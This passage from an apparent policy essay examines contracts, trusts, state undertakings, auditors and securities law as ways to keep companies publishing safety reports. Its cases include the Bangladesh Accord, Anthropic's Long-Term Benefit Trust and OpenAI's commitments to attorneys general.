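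The inventories have lasted well, but the statute may have had little to do with it. They survived the change of president in 2021, when only the executive order required them. No president has yet had a strong reason to end them. Trump created them, and Brookings notes that both administrations wanted agencies to adopt more AI, so a growing list reflected well on either one. The statutory duty is also temporary, since the Advancing American AI Act requires the inventories for only five years, until around the start of 2028. Unless Congress renews it, the inventories will again depend on an order and a memo.

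## Contracts, boards and outside auditors

A founder who wants the company to keep publishing a report can give someone else some power over the next chief executive. The founder might sign a contract, change the company's constitution, make promises to a state official, hire an auditor or sell shares to the public.

| Arrangement | Who can enforce it | Against whom | How it can end |
|---|---|---|---|
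| Contract with unions | Those who signed it | A company that signed | The term runs out, or the parties agree to stop |
| Trust that elects directors | The trustees | Directors, by replacing them | Those with enough votes change the trust's terms |
| Undertakings to a state official | The official, in court | The organization that gave them | Both sides consent |
| Outside audit | The company and the auditor | Each other | Either lets the engagement lapse |
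| Statements to investors | Shareholders and the securities regulator | The company, sometimes its directors | Someone buys out the public shareholders |

### The Bangladesh Accord

In April 2013 the Rana Plaza building near Dhaka collapsed, killing more than 1,100 garment workers. Auditors had visited at least two of its factories, but nobody had hired them to check whether the building was structurally sound.

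Within weeks, clothing brands and two global union federations, IndustriALL and UNI, signed the Accord on Fire and Building Safety in Bangladesh. About 200 brands from over 20 countries joined, according to Covington (2018), the law firm that represented the unions, and the agreement covered more than 1,600 suppliers. Each brand had to make its suppliers carry out the repairs that the Accord's inspectors ordered, and had to help make them affordable.

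The Accord also made it a contractual duty to publish inspection reports for every factory online, normally within six weeks. A committee with equal numbers of brand and union representatives appointed the chief inspector, but it could not interfere with the inspector's work, including the publishing of reports, without clear evidence of misconduct or incompetence. A new chief executive at one brand therefore could not stop the reports.

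If a brand broke its promises, another signatory could complain to the committee and then take the case to binding arbitration, but workers and readers of the reports could not. The Permanent Court of Arbitration's *Settlement of Bangladesh Accord Arbitrations* (2018) records that the unions brought two cases in 2016. According to The Fashion Law's *As Brands Adopt New Bangladesh Accord*, the unions alleged that two brands had neither made suppliers meet the repair deadlines nor helped with the cost. Both brands settled, one for $2.3 million.

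There were only two arbitration cases among 200 brands, which may mean that the threat of arbitration worked, or that the unions could rarely afford to use it. IndustriALL's *Bangladesh Accord arbitration cases* (2018) credits both settlements to lawyers who worked for free. The cases took about two years, and the tribunal closed them on 17 July 2018, seven weeks after the Accord expired. Both concerned repairs, so they don't show whether arbitrators would have ordered a brand to keep publishing.

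The arbitration was also much less open than the inspections. In one case, the Permanent Court of Arbitration's *Termination Order* (2018) was published with the brand's name removed. Anyone could look up a cracked column in a particular factory, but they could not look up which brand had allegedly failed to get its suppliers' factories repaired.

### Renewal, and a rival without unions

The Accord ran for five years, and no brand had to sign another. The parties agreed on a successor in June 2017, almost a year early. Dzida, Staes Polet and colleagues reported in *Update on Bangladesh Accord and Landmark Arbitration Rulings* that over 50 brands had already joined, and nearly 200 had signed by the time it took effect on 1 June 2018. An International Accord followed in 2021 and later expanded to Pakistan.

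However, the contract could not bind the Bangladeshi state. Factory owners and the government wanted the foreign programme to leave, and a court ordered its Dhaka office to close. After long negotiations, a local council took over the inspections in June 2020. Its board included factory owners as well as brands and unions.

Walmart, Gap and other mainly North American companies founded the Alliance for Bangladesh Worker Safety in July 2013, partly because they feared that the Accord would expose them to lawsuits at home. The Alliance had fewer than 30 members and covered about 700 factories. Like the Accord, it inspected factories, published the results and had a five-year term. But its members owed their duties to one another, and no union could take them to arbitration.

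The Accord's binding terms did not obviously lead to faster repairs. When the Alliance closed in December 2018, it reported that its factories had finished 93% of the required work. The Accord's figure was about 85% when its first term ended seven months earlier. The Alliance had cut ties with more than 170 factories, many of which had fallen behind, which would have raised its average. Even so, it's hard to see a safety advantage in these figures that could be credited to the Accord's arbitration clause.

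The two programmes differed more once their terms ended. The Alliance shut on schedule, and some members moved to a smaller monitoring body, Nirapon, again without unions as parties. The Accord's brands signed up for another term. The unions probably did more than arbitration to bring about that renewal. They had staff, seats on the committee and allies ready to publicly name any brand that refused to sign. Arbitration is a poor explanation because the first Accord did not require anyone to renew it. Fung and colleagues found that disclosure lasts better when organized groups act for readers, and the Accord's contract gave such a group a formal role.

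A comparison of two programmes can't settle the question, though, especially since companies chose which one to join. The companies most worried about being bound joined the Alliance, and they might have been the first to leave any agreement.

### Anthropic's trust

Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must balance profit against a stated public purpose. Its Long-Term Benefit Trust is designed to have five trustees with no financial stake in the company. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus for its November share listing, the Trust holds a special share that lets it elect and remove a majority of the directors, currently four of seven. The seven founders hold another special share, which carries 50.1% of the votes on most other matters, including the election of the remaining directors.

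Investors who think safety reports are a waste of money therefore can't vote in a board to end them. But the Trust has little direct power over what the company publishes. According to the prospectus, the trustees have no authority over daily management or strategy (Popular AI, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude*). Williams and Freund describe one exception. If Anthropic goes ahead with a model partly because it would add little to the danger that rivals already pose, both the board and the Trust must approve the Risk Report. Since April 2026, the Trust can also request an outside review of a report.

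The Trust's hold on the board has been weaker in practice than on paper. loops (2026), in *Anthropic's corporate structure*, notes that one of the Trust's four directors resigned in May 2026 and that the Trust had not named a replacement by early October. The vacancy weakened the Trust without any rule change, leaving three directors chosen by the Trust and three chosen by shareholders, with the chief executive breaking ties. The seat was still empty in late October, according to a TechCrunch report relayed in 凤凰网's *Anthropic上市在即* (2026). Since the Trust had appointed another of the four, Vas Narasimhan, only in April, its appointees seem to have held a majority for just a few weeks.

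The terms for overriding Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust were secret for years. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* argued that stockholders could apparently overrule or abolish the Trust. It also quoted lawyers' account that the company and certain groups of large, long-term stockholders could enforce the trust agreement. The lawyers did not list users of Anthropic's models or the wider public. The agreement was still unpublished in early October 2026. loops found no override in the company's charter, which requires the Trust's consent to convert the Trust's share, and inferred that any override must be in the agreement.

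In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) concluded from the prospectus that the founders and employees together could overrule the Trust. 凤凰网 describes a narrower check. For one of the Trust's four seats, the board's nominating committee can reject the Trust's choice and send the decision to a vote of employees. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* reports that Daniela Amodei, the company's president, sits on that committee. A senior executive can therefore help block a director whose job includes supervising executives.

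Anthropic has planned for its founders' departure in more detail than most companies. Once most of them leave and their special share lapses, the board will divide into three groups that serve staggered three-year terms, so an outsider would need at least two rounds of elections to replace most of it. Kevin Frazier, a law scholar, called the choice of trustees "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals" in an interview for *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026). The trustees choose their own successors, which protects them from a hostile chief executive but also makes it hard for outsiders to replace them if they are passive.

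The Trust's only known acts so far are appointing directors and new trustees, most recently the Harvard physicist Christopher Stubbs (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*). There is no public record of it removing a director or refusing to approve a Risk Report. Anthropic's policy required the board to consult the Trust before dropping the pause promise in February 2026. If the trustees objected, they did so privately and did not prevent the change.

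Delaware law also lets shareholders sue the directors of a public benefit corporation for failing to balance profit and purpose. If the company is listed, they must hold 2% of its shares, or shares worth $2 million if that is less. At the $1.5 trillion valuation expected before Anthropic's listing, 2% would have been $30 billion, so the $2 million threshold makes a suit possible for many more investors. They would have trouble winning, since courts defer to directors who are informed and have no conflict of interest. The law also requires the company to report to shareholders at least every two years on how it has promoted its public purpose, though the company largely decides how to measure that.

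### OpenAI's board and its undertakings

On 17 November 2023, OpenAI's board fired Sam Altman, the chief executive, for not being "consistently candid" with it. Four days later, after a staff revolt and pressure from investors, Altman was back, and most of the directors who had fired him were leaving. An independent review later found that a breakdown in trust, rather than concerns about safety, had led to the firing. The board had the legal right to fire Altman, but it couldn't run the company without the staff or the investors.

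OpenAI's restructuring in October 2025 gave the attorneys general of Delaware and California a say in its governance. The company wanted to turn its business into a public benefit corporation controlled by its nonprofit parent, and the attorneys general, who supervise charities, could have gone to court to stop it. They agreed not to object in return for a list of commitments from OpenAI.

The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) sets out the main governance terms. On safety and security, directors of OpenAI's for-profit company must consider only its mission, not shareholders' profits. The nonprofit keeps a Safety and Security Committee that can halt a model's release even when OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow it. The committee's chair may attend the company's board meetings but not serve on the board.

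The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) with OpenAI is a signed agreement that ends only if both sides consent in writing. A San Francisco court resolves disputes. A new chief executive of OpenAI would inherit the agreement and could not cancel it alone.

The memorandum also contains a transparency commitment, which is unusual among the arrangements here. The company must publish "fully public reports at least annually that demonstrate its progress toward its mission". A court can enforce this commitment, unlike a system card. But the memorandum doesn't list what the reports must contain, and a duty to demonstrate progress could produce reports that resemble a brochure more than a set of test results.

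Other terms are looser than they appear. OpenAI can materially change the committee's authority as long as it gives the attorney general advance notice. The nonprofit's board can also give up the shares that let it control the company, although it must give 21 days' notice before agreeing to lose its right to appoint directors. Notice gives the state time to sue, and the attorney general can hire experts at the nonprofit's expense to review such a change. Enforcement then depends on who holds that office. Both attorneys general are elected, and a successor with other priorities could ignore a breach, or in California agree to end the memorandum.

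Robert Weissman of Public Citizen told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the nonprofit's control "is illusory", because there was no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the business. A year later, the committee is still not publicly known to have stopped a release. OpenAI did delay GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026, but *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) attributes the delay to concerns that researchers raised, and it was the company's head of safety systems who explained it. The committee may have played a part in private, or managers may have acted knowing that it could overrule them. Stokel-Walker explains that, under OpenAI's safety framework, Altman or someone he designates makes the final decision on whether a model is safe enough to release.

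One easily checked undertaking was that, within a year of the restructuring, the nonprofit would have a second director who did not also sit on the company's board. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, became a director of the nonprofit and a non-voting observer at the company in September 2026, about a month before the deadline.

### Who hires the auditor

An auditor can report only on what the client agrees to show. At Anthropic, an outside party checks once a year whether the company has followed the main procedures in its safety policy. This check can show whether the right people approved a report, but not whether they judged the danger correctly. In the few cases where the policy requires an outside review of a Risk Report, the reviewer assesses whether the material Anthropic removed, which ordinary readers cannot see, would change the conclusions.

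Anthropic argues that broader reviews aren't feasible yet because no well-established organizations exist to do them. Williams and Freund reply that a promise to use such organizations would encourage people to set them up.

Who pays an auditor matters as much as how much access the auditor gets. The six companies that signed the White House accord each have until 31 December 2026 to hire an auditor, and Illinois will require yearly audits from 2028. In both cases the developer hires the auditor, who risks losing a client by writing a harsh report.

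Factories in the Indian state of Gujarat chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution. The economists Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan tested an alternative. For a randomly chosen group of factories, they assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and had other people repeat some of the measurements. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory was within the legal limit, and the factories went on to cut their pollution. The researchers made several changes together, so the result doesn't show how much the method of payment mattered on its own. Pollution is also easier to measure than the risk from an AI model. Still, the experiment is strong evidence that auditors' honesty depends on who hires and checks them.

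A company can usually end a voluntary audit without telling anyone, by letting the auditor's contract run out and hiring a less strict firm. But under US securities rules, a listed company that changes its financial auditor must announce the change within four business days and describe any recent disagreements, and the departing auditor must state in a public letter whether it agrees with the company's account. The White House accord has no such rule for safety auditors. A founder could write a similar requirement into the auditor's contract, so that the next chief executive would have to explain publicly why the auditor left.

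### What a listed company tells investors

Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November 2026, which gave many more people grounds to sue it. Under the Securities Act of 1933, people who buy shares in a public offering can claim damages if the prospectus contains an important false statement or misleading omission, without having to prove that the company meant to deceive them. Directors can be liable too, unless they took reasonable care. For later statements, such as those in an annual report, investors generally have to show that the company lied or was reckless.

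This does encourage companies to disclose facts. Less than three weeks after loops complained about the secrecy of Anthropic's structure, the prospectus described five classes of shares and how the founders would vote theirs. In November, the company also admitted in a filing for investors that it had reached its threshold for automated research.

Courts tend to dismiss claims about promises too vague for an investor to rely on. Google put its motto "Don't Be Evil" in its 2004 prospectus, but the words were not legally binding, according to ABC News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026). The same article cites experts who think Anthropic has left itself wide leeway to decide how to measure its benefit to society. Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic's prospectus plays down both the danger of AI and the company's willingness to pay for safety, and reads it as ruling out slowing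 down unless rivals do too. Five weeks later, Anthropic delayed its next training run without waiting for its rivals, so it was apparently willing to do more than it would promise investors.

A listed company that publishes misleading safety figures can face large claims from shareholders. Massey Energy, an American coal company, told investors that its accident rates were better than the industry's. After an explosion killed 29 of its miners in 2010, shareholders sued over its claims about safety, and the company's new owner settled for $265 million. Saying nothing carries less risk, because the US Supreme Court ruled in 2024 that investors can't sue under the main anti-fraud rule over a pure omission, only over one that makes another statement misleading. A listed AI developer could therefore face a large claim for publishing a false safety report but might face none for ceasing to publish,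 unless it had told investors that the reports would continue.

A buyer can remove even this protection by taking the company private, as Elon Musk did with Twitter in 2022. Stavros Gadinis, a law professor, told ABC News that Twitter's directors could hardly have refused such a high offer, even if they thought Musk was the wrong owner. The directors of a public benefit corporation would have more freedom to refuse. At Anthropic, a buyer would also need the agreement of the founders, whose 50.1% voting share doesn't shrink when the company issues more shares. But if a majority of the remaining founders can't agree on how to vote, their votes generally follow those of the ordinary shareholders, according to Popular AI.
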